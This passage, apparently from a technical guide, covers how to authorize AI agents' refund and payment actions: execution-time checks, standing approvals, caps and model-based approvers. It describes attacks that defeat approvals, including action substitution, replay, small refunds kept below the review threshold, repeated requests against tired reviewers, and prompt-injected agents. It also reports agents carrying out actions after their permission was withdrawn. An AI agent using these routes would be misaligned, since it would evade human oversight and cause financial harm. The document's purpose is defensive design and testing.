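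| 1. The token is authentic | The approval service's signature is valid, and the token names refund-service as its audience | A forged token, or one issued for another service |
| 2. The approver is entitled | The reviewer may approve up to EUR 500 and did not request the refund | An approval by someone without the authority |
| 3. The approval is in force | It is not yet 14:12, and the reviewer has not withdrawn the approval | An old or cancelled approval |
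| 4. The digests match | The action about to run has the digest h1 | A refund of EUR 1,840.00, or one to another card |
| 5. The resource version is current | C-1042 is still at version 7 | A second refund after a colleague's |
| 6. The approval is unused | No earlier request has used it | A repeat of the same refund |

The service verifies the signature first because it can't rely on anything else in the token until then. It checks for earlier use last so that a request that fails another check doesn't use up a valid approval.

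For the third check, the service has to look up withdrawals in the approval service's records, because the token's signature stays valid even after the reviewer withdraws approval. The second check also needs a lookup if the company rejects approvals given under an older limit.

### Using up the approval and paying in one step

Any of these results can be out of date by the time the service pays. If two copies of the request arrive together, the service can see the approval as unused both times and pay twice, so the customer receives EUR 368.00. If the service marks the approval as used after the payment, a crash between the two steps leaves an approval that can be used again. Marking it before the payment means that a crash at that point leaves the customer without a refund.

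A database transaction avoids both problems. It is a group of steps that the database carries out completely or not at all:

```
begin transaction
  lock the approval and case C-1042
  stop unless the approval is unused, unexpired and not withdrawn
  stop unless the case is at version 7
  mark the approval as used
  record an order to refund EUR 184.00 to the card behind P-77
  move the case to version 8
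commit
```

The lock makes the second copy of the request wait, and by the time that copy proceeds, the approval has already been used. Moving the case to version 8 immediately, without waiting for the payment system to report the refund, also blocks any other approval given at version 7. The order is an entry in the company's own database, and a separate program then sends that entry to the payment provider.

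Checking again just before paying is not enough, because another program can still change the case between the check and the payment. *Mind the Gap* tested fused tools, which run a check and the action that depends on it without returning to the language model in between. They cut the average interval between the two from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds, which is still long enough for such a change.

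Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested what happens when an authorization becomes invalid after a successful check but before the write. The tests covered a browser, a ticket service and a service that coordinates several agents. In all three, software that only reread the resource before writing made the unauthorized change, while software that checked the authorization under the same lock as the write refused it.

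### Paying from the stored record

The service should execute the action record that the approval service stored and ignore any amount or payee that the agent sends with the token, so that there is only one version to execute. Comparing digests also catches a changed amount, but only if the service computes the digest from exactly the data it then executes. If one program computes the digest and another reads the agent's message again, the two may interpret the message differently, for example if it contains two amounts.

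In ASU, the agent only needs to return the approval's opaque identifier. If it also resends the action and the digest differs from that of the approved action, the gateway reports a conflict and runs nothing. A company should log these conflicts, because a properly working agent should not need to change a refund after approval.

An execution service at another company may not be able to reach the stored record, in which case the agent has to deliver the record along with the token. The service should then keep the bytes it received, compute the digest from them and execute those same bytes. Wherever the record is stored, the agent must not be able to edit it, but several agent frameworks don't meet this condition.

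Kodathala and colleagues tested substitution, replay and a redirected file link. They scripted a fully compromised agent and ran it against several approval designs, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and design. They counted an attack as successful only if the effect appeared in a simulated ledger, whatever the agent reported.

| Attack after the approval | Approval of a whole session | Approval bound to the action (ASU) |
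|---|---|---|
| Substitution: the agent changes the action | 100% succeeded | 0% |
| Replay: the agent uses the approval again | 100% succeeded | 0% |
| Link swap: the agent redirects an approved file path to another file | 100% succeeded | 0% |

One-time codes also failed every time against the link swap. These results are uniform because they follow from the designs, so the trials confirm that the gateway's code works as designed, but they don't measure how often such attacks happen.

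### Commit-time authorization

A refund has one approval and one case, but other actions depend on facts from several systems. Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule for them, *commit-time authorization*. At the moment an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must authorize exactly that action. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Condition when the action takes effect | Example for the refund |
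|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval of this exact action is in force | The reviewer's approval of h1 |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | C-1042 is at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete | The warehouse has booked in the returned goods |
| Binding | The requested action is the approved one | EUR 184.00 to the card behind P-77 |
| Eligibility | This route to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

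Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and the company decides which of the other requirements apply to an action. The rule alone doesn't make approvals single-use, so a refund policy has to add that requirement.

All the evidence must belong to the same approval. Santos-Grueiro shows why with a ticket example that applies equally to C-1042. A reviewer gives approval 3 while the case is at version 7. A colleague then records a partial credit, which moves the case to version 8. Another reviewer gives approval 4 at version 8 and withdraws it a minute later, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

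| | Is it in force? | Was it given at the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, at version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, withdrawn | Yes, at version 8 |

A service might check separately that some approval is in force and that some approval was given at the current version. Both checks succeed, and the company pays EUR 184.00 to a customer who has already received part of it. Each fact is genuine and current, yet no valid approval covers the case as it now stands. The difference is in the order of two logical conditions:

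```
Safe:    one approval meets every condition
Unsafe:  every condition is met by some approval
```

Commit-time authorization enforces the safe version by requiring each piece of evidence to identify the approval it belongs to. The refund gets the same protection more simply because the digest h1 includes version 7 as a field. If approval 4 were still in force, the refund could go ahead under it, even though approval 3 is out of date.

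Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that an action governed by this rule takes effect only with a complete, valid justification. The proofs assume that every protected action passes through the checking service, that the policy lists every relevant fact, and that each check happens in the same step as the change. They don't cover the Python code. Two approvals were mixed only in tests constructed to make that happen.

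### Seventeen published failures

Other mismatches between approval and action have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product executed, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after something it depended on had changed.

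| Product | What the user approved | What the product executed | Did something change after approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The command on the screen | The command with arguments the screen had left out | No |
| OpenClaw | A run on one machine | The run on another machine | No |
| Claude Code | A plugin at a fixed version | The latest version on a branch of the same name | No |
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | The script after someone had rewritten it | Yes |
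| Cursor | An entry for a tool server | The command in that entry after a later edit | Yes |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The action after the policy had become stricter | Yes |

In 12 of the 17 advisories, the action needed to be compared completely with the approval. Nothing had changed in these cases, so checking again for changes would not have helped. In the other five, the user's decision rested on a fact that later changed, so even a perfect record of the decision was not enough. The vendors' fixes each check one particular fact, mostly at execution. The advisories show that these failures happen, but 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they do not show how common the failures are.

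### What the checks stopped in running agents

LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then run the approved action, but it doesn't reread the approval or the affected record first. Santos-Grueiro gave five language models ticket tasks in this framework and changed a fact that the approval depended on after the model had requested its write. The change took effect in 23 runs containing 28 writes, and LangChain alone carried out all 28 without valid authorization. With a check added before the tool ran and repeated inside the ticket service, none went through.

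The models could not have prevented these writes because they had no turn between the change and the execution. In a separate set of tasks, they did have a chance to notice the change. Without any signal of it, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks through an unauthorized action, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. A timely notice reduced these counts to one for GPT and none for Sonnet. Notices therefore help, but a reviewer can still withdraw an approval after the agent's last check.

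Santos-Grueiro also tested coding agents on the OpenHands platform. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed two old software bugs and then published the result. In some runs, they lost permission to publish to production, the live system, after reading that they had it. The publishing service let all 12 unauthorized publications through when it checked only that the code repository was unchanged, and none when it also checked the permission in the same step as publishing.

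After those refusals, the agents followed their instructions and published to a test environment, for which they had separate permission, in 11 of 12 runs. They stopped in the other run. The code passed its tests in every run, including the unauthorized ones, so passing the tests was not evidence of permission. Two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence about the checks.

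These checks add little delay. CommitGate, the software Santos-Grueiro wrote to select a complete justification, took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on the initial check than simpler software enforcing the same rule. That difference doesn't include the time the check itself takes. The whole process, including a permit passed between two services and the final write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is too short for someone waiting for a refund to notice.

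### Files and rules outside the record

An action can depend on something the record doesn't contain. Hossen (2026) studied this in software deployment in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*. A reviewer approves a workflow file, which lists the steps for putting software into operation. The workflow then reads other files, such as one that sets the software's access rights. If someone edits that second file after the approval, the workflow file's digest stays the same.

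In the histories of 20 public code repositories, 542 commits (saved sets of changes) altered a file that the approved run would read. In 296 of them (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same, so a check on that file alone would have missed the change. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%, which is still too many changes to miss. The commits were ordinary edits by developers, not attacks.

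Hossen demonstrated the consequences on local copies of two repositories. In one, an edit outside the approved workflow gave a deployed program permission to write to a storage area. In the other, a one-line edit lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both edits, but a digest covering every file the run reads caught them.

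With the larger digest, an approval meant to last across changes would have to be renewed after 542 of the 5,251 commits, about one in ten, compared with 246 if it covered only the approved file. The additional 296 are the changes that the smaller digest misses. For a single run, the company can avoid listing files by approving one saved state of the whole repository and running exactly that state.

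Someone must also decide which files belong in the digest, and an agent is an unreliable choice. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, to bind the necessary files, and examined 62 of their records. The digest was correct in 61, but the agents bound five different sets of files for the same deployment. Two records included none of the 42 files that defined what the deployment would create. Hossen recommends that the checking software compute the digest itself. It should also get the list of files from a source it can check independently, such as the deployment tool, which can report the files it uses.

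A refund also has dependencies, though fewer. The entry "refund rules, version 12" in the record is useful only if every edit to the rules produces a new version number. If an administrator can raise a limit from EUR 500 to EUR 5,000 and leave the number at 12, the check will still pass. A digest of the rules file would reveal that edit. The company should treat the table of currency decimals and the settings that select the payment provider's account in the same way, because both can change the payment made from a correct record.

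### When the refund succeeds but the reply is lost

The transaction in the company's database can't include the payment provider, which has its own systems. Between the two, a request can succeed while its reply disappears:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:03:00 | The company's software sends the refund to the provider |
| 14:03:01 | The provider refunds EUR 184.00 |
| 14:03:02 | The connection fails before the reply arrives |
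| 14:03:30 | The software stops waiting and can't tell whether the refund happened |
| 14:03:31 | The software sends the refund again |

Without further protection, the last step could pay the customer twice. An *idempotency key* prevents this by attaching a unique value to the request, which the provider uses to recognise a repeat. If the first request succeeded, the provider returns the saved result, as described in Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*. Adyen's *API idempotency* says merchants can safely retry with the same key after a timeout.

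The key only works if it stays the same across retries, so the agent shouldn't choose it. The execution service can create one key for each approval and save it in the same transaction that marks the approval as used. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a related design that puts the key inside the single-use permission to act and uses up that permission before the action runs. This design cannot guarantee on its own that an outside service acts exactly once, because that service must either recognise repeats or share a transaction with the sender.

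Providers' rules for these keys differ in ways that matter for refunds:

- **Changed details.** If the repeated request has a different amount, Stripe returns an error, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. A retry for EUR 1,840.00 under the original key would therefore fail.
- **Old keys.** Stripe can remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and then treats a repeat as a new request. After a long outage, the company's software should look up the refunds on P-77 before it tries again.
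- **Saved errors.** Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explains that the system also saves errors once it has begun to execute a request, so the same key keeps returning the same error. It doesn't save earlier failures, such as a rejected login or too many requests, and the sender can retry those.
- **Different promises.** Braintree undertakes to avoid duplicate actions such as a second refund, but not to return the same response every time.

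By default, Adyen also stops the refunds on a payment from adding up to more than the amount collected, so a second refund of EUR 184.00 on P-77 would fail even with a new key. A repeated partial refund of EUR 60.00 would still go through, because the total of EUR 120.00 is below the limit.

The agent may also not receive a reply from the execution service. Suppose it repeats its request at 14:13. By then the approval has been used and has expired, and the case is at version 8, so three of the six checks fail even though the refund succeeded. If the service reports only that the approval has expired, the agent may request a new one and start a second refund. After verifying the token, the service should therefore look for a saved result under that approval. If it finds one and the request is for the same action, it should return that result and stop.

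### Approvals and cases in separate databases

The transaction shown earlier assumes that approvals and cases share a database. Many companies keep them apart, so the reviewer can withdraw the approval in one database while the execution service is changing the case in the other. Santos-Grueiro handles this with a *reservation*, a short-lived permit for one exact action:

1. The approval service confirms that the approval is in force and issues a reservation. For the refund it would contain h1, version 7, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
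2. The execution service uses up the reservation and changes the case in a single transaction in its own database.

A withdrawal after the first step doesn't cancel the reservation. If reservations last one second, a refund can still go ahead up to about a second after the reviewer has withdrawn the approval, plus any difference between the two services' clocks. A shorter period reduces this risk but causes more reservations to expire unused. Santos-Grueiro measured the effect with 16 requests at a time, each for a different ticket:

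| Life of a reservation | Completed, with both services on one machine | Completed, with the services on two machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 95.5% | 96.75% |
| 0.3 seconds | 99.95% | 100% |
| 1 second | 100% | 100% |

For refunds, a limit of 0.3 seconds or one second looks reasonable, since a reviewer is unlikely to withdraw an approval within that time. The right value depends on the company's software. In an earlier test on a desktop computer, where a single program sent all 16 requests, almost none finished within 0.1 seconds because that program was too slow.

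The approval service should also allow only one reservation at a time for each approval. Before replacing an expired reservation, the approval service should confirm that the execution service didn't use it.

### The cost of refusing when in doubt

A service that fails closed will also refuse some refunds that customers are owed. The version check causes many of these refusals, because C-1042 moves to version 8 even when a colleague only adds a note about the customer's telephone number. Santos-Grueiro tested nine harmless changes of this kind. Checks based on one counter for the whole service blocked the authorized action in all nine cases, while checks based only on facts relevant to the action never blocked it.

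A company could therefore keep a separate version number that covers payments, refunds and payees but not notes. However, a note may be relevant, for example if it reports that someone has taken over the customer's email account. Staff would then need a field for putting refunds on hold, and updating that field would have to change the version number.

Running one approved action can also invalidate another. Suppose the agent proposes a refund and an address correction on C-1042, and the reviewer approves both at version 7. Whichever runs first moves the case to version 8, so the service refuses the other. In the LangChain tests, all five models caused this by grouping two changes to one ticket. Three then obtained a new approval and finished, while the other two left the second change undone.

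Even capable models often fail to recover from a refusal. In 42 of the service tasks, the agent could still have finished legitimately by updating a fact, completing an earlier step or correcting the request. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. It may help to give the agent a reason that points to the next step, such as "the case has changed since the approval" instead of "not authorized". Any approved refund that the agent abandons should go to a person, or the customer may never receive it.

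An outage of the approval service would block every refund of EUR 100 or more through this route. Santos-Grueiro didn't test this kind of outage. A company that can't wait for the service to recover could let two supervisors make urgent refunds by hand and record them on the case. A switch that turns off the checks would be more dangerous, because an attacker who could cause an outage could then get refunds paid without approval.

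## Standing approvals, batches and how often to ask

The checks at execution protect one refund that one person approved. A busy service desk may handle hundreds of refunds a day, and reviewers who have to approve each one tend to stop reading the requests. A single broad approval saves them time, but it covers refunds that nobody has looked at.

### What happens when people approve all day

The best field data come from coding. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

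Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more other requests.

The testers had little of their own to lose in a test environment, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the people who clicked fastest. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is large and is what fatigue would produce.

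Tired users also write their own broad approvals. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people engage more with a few large questions than with many small ones. They may be rejecting plans because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But approving a plan doesn't restrict the actions that follow, so less frequent approvals need limits that software can enforce.

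### A standing approval with limits

A *standing approval* is one approval that covers several later actions within stated limits. Suppose the customer on C-1042 also sends back reusable crates every week, and the company owes a deposit of EUR 110 to EUR 150 each time. Every refund is above the EUR 100 threshold, so a reviewer would have to approve almost the same payment each week. One standing approval could cover a month:

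| Limit | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Refund of a crate deposit | Using the approval for another kind of payment |
| Payee | The card behind P-77 | Paying anyone else |
| Amount | At most EUR 150 per refund | One large refund |
| Total | At most EUR 500 | Many refunds that add up to too much |
| Uses | At most four | A long series of small refunds |
| Expiry | 30 days | Use long after the reason has gone |
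| Requester | Agent "service-desk-2" | Use by another agent |

The reviewer should judge this approval by its worst outcome, which is EUR 500 paid to this customer without good reason. Four refunds of EUR 150 would total EUR 600, which exceeds the reviewer's limit of EUR 500, so the system has to check the total against that limit as well as each refund.

In ASU, the reviewer creates a standing approval by ticking "allow similar" on the approval screen. The gateway builds it from the action on display, so the agent can't choose its terms. Only the amount and free text may vary, the amount up to a maximum and the text up to a set length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. The approval also has a total, a number of uses and an expiry, and it works for only one tool in one session. (A month of crate refunds would outlast most sessions, which is why the table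 names the agent instead.)

Kodathala and colleagues proved in Tamarin that such an approval can't authorize a different recipient, a larger amount or an extra use. The proof doesn't cover the free text, so an agent with a standing approval to email a customer could write something harmful in the message.

A standing approval also can't use the version check, because each refund moves C-1042 to a new version and an approval tied to version 7 would work only once. Trusted code should instead check for something like a new warehouse entry for the crates, and accept each entry only once. Otherwise the agent could collect four deposits for a single return.

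Careless reviewing does more damage with standing approvals than with single approvals. In one simulated attack, the agent tried to use a standing approval for status emails to reach a new recipient. With a simulated reviewer who reads the screen but sometimes overlooks a changed address, standing approvals reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero. With one who approves 30% of requests unread, they raised it from 30% to 70%, because a careless click on a standing approval also approves its later uses. A company could reduce this risk by giving standing approvals their own screen that shows the worst outcome, instead of a tick box on another request.

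### How AP2 handles purchases in the user's absence

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies similar limits to shopping. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, working groups at the FIDO Alliance are responsible for standardising the protocol further.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed documents called *mandates*. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent buys. The companies that handle the payment check the payment mandate. A *closed* mandate authorizes one specific purchase, while an *open* mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found.

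If the user is present, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs its contents and price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and sends them to a *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model may control.
3. The user sees the purchase there and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both closed mandates.
4. The merchant compares the digest in the checkout mandate with the digest of the cart it signed.

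Both mandates contain the digest of the same signed cart, so the agent can't use the payment for a different purchase.

A user may also want the agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below USD 100. In that case the user approves open mandates, which contain the limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies then check the purchase against the limits. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can insist on asking the user again.

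AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits much like those on the crate approval: permitted payees, a range for each amount, a total budget, a frequency and number of payments, and a range of dates. In its worked example, the user allows payments of up to USD 200 to one merchant for one hour, and the agent spends USD 199.

A budget works only if somebody keeps a running total. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* lists preventing double spending as one of the shopping agent's tasks, and the specification forbids an agent to present further open mandates until it has received a rejection for the previous one. An agent under an attacker's control would ignore both. The companies that check the mandates therefore need to keep their own total. Kodathala and colleagues confirmed in tests that without one, two payments can each pass the budget check even though together they exceed the budget.

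Payments and budgets in AP2 may also use different units. AP2 writes payments in whole cents, so USD 199 is 19900. Its definition of a budget doesn't name a unit, but the example has a maximum of 1000.00. Software that compared the two numbers directly would refuse a USD 199 purchase under a budget meant to be USD 1,000.

If an agent exceeds a broad authorization, US law often leaves the loss with the customer or the merchant, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. A consumer who gives an agent access to a bank account is presumed to have authorized its transfers, even those outside the agreed limits. With a credit card, the consumer can dispute goods they did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss. A business generally has to accept a payment order if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good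 faith. The law is less settled for disputes between the user and the agent's provider, which depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. AP2's signed mandates and receipts can supply such records, but the specification doesn't settle how to resolve these disputes.

### One approval for a batch

A batch also reduces the number of requests, but every action in it is known before approval. For example, a reviewer could approve one list of refunds at the end of the day instead of answering a separate request for each.

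Article 5(3) of the EU's payment standards lets a payer confirm a batch with one authentication code, provided the code is specific to the total amount and to the payees. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether the code had to cover every account number, since a batch file can contain thousands. The European Banking Authority's (EBA) *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* says that it must cover every payee, and that changing, adding or deleting a single IBAN must invalidate it. The payer doesn't have to read the whole list, but EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* says that payers should be able to check the payees if they wish.

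For refunds, binding only the total and the payees isn't enough:

| Case | Approved refund | Refund after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| C-1042 | EUR 184.00 | EUR 20.00 |
| C-1051 | EUR 96.00 | EUR 96.00 |
| C-1060 | EUR 20.00 | EUR 184.00 |
| Total | EUR 300.00 | EUR 300.00 |

The total and the three payees are the same in both columns, but the customer on C-1060 receives EUR 164 too much. A digest of the complete action records would change, because each record includes its amount.

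If one case changes after the approval, for example because a colleague refunds C-1042 by hand, the execution service should refuse that refund, but the other two are still correct. Storing a separate digest for each refund in the approval lets the service check and pay them individually. The reviewer's limit should apply to the batch's total, since otherwise someone with a limit of EUR 500 could approve 50 refunds of EUR 400 in one click.

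### Small refunds that add up

An agent can avoid the reviewer altogether by keeping each refund below EUR 100. Six refunds of EUR 90 move EUR 540, and nobody sees any of them. A *rolling cap* prevents this by adding up what the company has paid over a recent period. With a cap of EUR 200 in any 24 hours:

| Refund of EUR 90 | Total in 24 hours | Threshold only | Threshold and rolling cap |
|---|---|---|---|
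| First | EUR 90 | Paid | Paid |
| Second | EUR 180 | Paid | Paid |
| Third | EUR 270 | Paid | Held for a reviewer |
| Sixth | EUR 540 | Paid | Not reached if the reviewer refuses the third |

The approval screen for the third refund should show all three, because EUR 90 looks harmless by itself.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated the same trick with ten payments of USD 50. The agent always reached its goal of USD 500 without a cap, but never with ASU's default cap of USD 200 or five actions in ten minutes. Once an agent reaches the cap, it needs a new approval, even if a standing approval would otherwise cover the action.

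The limit should apply to a rolling 24-hour period. If the total reset at midnight, the agent could pay two refunds at 23:50 and two more at 00:10, moving EUR 360 in 20 minutes. A patient attacker could still take EUR 180 a day, or EUR 1,260 a week, so the company also needs a longer-term limit with a lower daily average, such as EUR 400 a month.

The cap's scope is harder to choose. If it applies to each card separately, an agent can send EUR 90 to each of six cards. If it applies to the whole service desk, ordinary work will reach EUR 200 within minutes. A company could combine a cap of EUR 200 per card with a much higher cap per agent, based on the total for a normal day. The payments company Dakota requires a similar overall limit in its software for agents. An agent's standing approval must have a limit across all payees before a customer can add a payee to it, because each new payee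 would otherwise add a new budget.

A running total can also be out of date. If the agent sends six requests at the same moment and the system reads the total before recording any of them, all six can pass. The database transaction that records a refund should therefore also lock and update the total. The total should include amounts the company has promised but not yet paid. Dakota counts scheduled payments against the budget for the period in which they fall due.

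### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

A cap adds up amounts, but some harmful combinations of actions have no amount to add. Suppose the agent is allowed to record returned goods as well as propose refunds. A customer's email misleads it into recording that the goods on C-1042 have arrived, and it then proposes the refund. The approval screen correctly shows a record of the return, but the reviewer can't tell that the agent made this record two minutes earlier.

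Hossain and colleagues designed the *Cumulative Consent Ledger* (CCL) for such sequences. Trusted software outside the agent records each tool call and its effects. When the agent writes a file or record from several sources, the software treats the result as derived from all of them. This may overstate the connection, but it keeps sensitive sources in the history. Before an important action, the software compares the combined effect with the user's original instructions and classifies it as allowed, a violation or unknown.

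The ledger's screen quotes those instructions word for word and shows the exact action. It then states the combined consequence in one sentence, with links to the steps behind it. For the refund, that sentence might read, "This refund relies on a return that the agent recorded itself." The screen leaves the reviewer to judge whether this breaks a rule.

In the experiment with 80 volunteers, the CCL screen arranged the facts around the action's consequence. Volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with it. In 12-step workflows, where a log is hardest to follow, they approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with CCL and 20 of 60 with the full log, although these groups are small.

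The software can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B:

| Result, of 120 runs each | Llama, no blocking | Llama, blocking | Qwen, no blocking | Qwen, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action carried out | 52 | 6 | 58 | 7 |
| Harmless task completed | 104 | 100 | 110 | 106 |

In a separate test with 120 violations, the software detected 107, missed seven and classified six as unknown. Its memory of earlier steps mattered most. It detected 86% of the violations that depended on those steps, but only 60% without the links between files and their sources, and 20% without any of the accumulated history. Attacks adapted to the software lowered the detection rate to 75%. The tests used scripted cases and complete records of what the agent did, which a company with many separate systems may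 not have.

### How many chances an attacker gets

An agent whose request is refused can try again with a different card or story. If the reviewer misses each bad request with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

```
1 - (1 - miss rate)^number of attempts
```

At a miss rate of 5%, ten attempts succeed 40% of the time, and three succeed 14% of the time. The measured miss rates are much higher:

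| Miss rate | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, assumed | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 24%, volunteers with the CCL screen | 24% | 56% | 94% |
| 86%, Anthropic's testers | 86% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

Limiting attempts greatly helps a careful reviewer but barely helps an inattentive one. Real decisions are also not independent. A reviewer who has just refused a strange request may look harder at the next one, and a tired reviewer may miss several in a row.

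Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that sends up to 30 different bad requests in one session. ASU's default limits allow one waiting request per session and six calls a minute, merge identical requests, and lock the agent out after three refusals. The attack always succeeded without limits against a simulated reviewer who sometimes overlooks a detail, and it succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with limits, depending on the policy. Each policy had only 20 trials, and the 95% interval for the default one runs from 39% to 78%.

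This result depends on the miss rates the researchers assumed. Three independent chances at 20%, their rate for a changed name in an email address, would give a 49% success rate, close to what they found. The lockout therefore works mainly by reducing the number of chances to about three. To lower the success rate further, the company would have to lock the agent out earlier or help the reviewer make fewer mistakes. After a lockout, somebody should also investigate why the agent kept asking.

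The same team modelled fatigue by assuming that each request in a session of ten tasks makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one. Their middle setting gave these results:

| When the system asks | Sessions in which an attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| For every action | 35% |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

Of the 31%, 25 percentage points came from actions that went ahead without a request, and only six came from requests the reviewer wrongly approved. Asking less often therefore improved the remaining decisions, but it also let through almost as many attacks as it prevented. The ranking of the policies changes with the assumed strength of fatigue, which nobody has measured for refunds. A company can measure it by inserting harmless test requests that reviewers ought to refuse, as Anthropic did, and comparing how many they catch early and late in a shift.

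### Letting a model approve

Some products now let a language model, which doesn't tire, decide whether to approve actions. Since August 2026, new sessions of Claude Code on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used *auto mode* by default. A second AI system checks each action and blocks those it considers destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. OpenAI's coding tool Codex offers a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic's view of asking people has changed quickly. The company still called approval of every command and file change a safe default in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature as a preview.

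The main evidence for the change is the study with 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and the testers caught only six that it had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. Auto mode's block rate also stayed the same throughout a session.

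Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest models without any added safeguards, so auto mode had little left to prevent. Auto mode did worse against attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, designed to get past it, and still missed 7% of them after improvements.

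Microsoft's ADR 0030, by contrast, doesn't accept a model's output as human approval. One argument for that rule is that a model's mistakes repeat. When Kodathala and colleagues put each request to the same models three times, every model's answers agreed on at least 91% of requests. An attacker who finds wording that works can therefore expect it to work again, against every company that uses the same model. Another argument is that a company may require a person's approval because it wants someone who had the authority to make the decision and can be questioned about it. A model's catch rate doesn't affect either.

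These positions conflict less at the refund desk than they seem to. Nobody reviews refunds below EUR 100, so a model that checks them replaces no human decision, and its main drawback is the time spent on refunds it wrongly holds back. Above EUR 100, a model can refuse a request or mark it for closer attention before the reviewer sees it, but only the reviewer can approve it. This would give the reviewer fewer bad requests to catch, but could also lead them to trust whatever the model lets through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

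## Negative authorization tests: what must be refused

A company can include every rule for the refund on C-1042 in its design and still pay EUR 1,840.00 because one program reads the wrong field. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this kind of fault because they mostly confirm that a valid refund goes through, which would also happen in a system with no approval checks. A *negative authorization test* sends the company's own system a request it must refuse, then confirms that the system refused it and that the request had no effect.

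### One valid refund and one change

Every test starts from the same situation. The reviewer approved the refund at 14:02, the case is at version 7, and the agent presents the approval at 14:03. The tester first runs this refund unchanged and confirms that it pays EUR 184.00 once, to the card behind P-77. Then the tester sets up the same refund with a fresh approval, changes one thing and sends it. The test passes only if:

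- the service refuses for the expected reason
- the payment ledger is unchanged
- the approval is in the state that the design specifies
- the log contains the attempt

The reason for a refusal matters because a request can fail by accident. To show that an approval for C-1042 doesn't work on C-1043, the tester needs a real case C-1043 with a refund due. If that case doesn't exist, the service refuses because it can't find it, even if no program compares the case numbers. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* raises the same doubt about a customer who edits the account number in a web address, since the page may fail because of an access check or only because the account doesn't exist.

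The tester has to read the payment ledger directly, because software can report success when the outcome is wrong. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) tested an invented refund in 14 sequences of events, such as a lost reply, a withdrawn permission or a payment that arrives late. They ran each sequence with every combination of three kinds of payment provider, four retry rules and two workflow programs, LangGraph and Temporal, for a total of 336 runs. A separate ledger, hidden from the software under test, recorded what the provider paid.

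The simplest rule sent the refund again under its old permission. On each program it reported success in 27 of 42 runs, but only 15 of those were correct. In the other 12, the provider paid the refund more than once. Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the rules themselves for comparison, so these numbers don't describe how LangGraph or Temporal behave by default.

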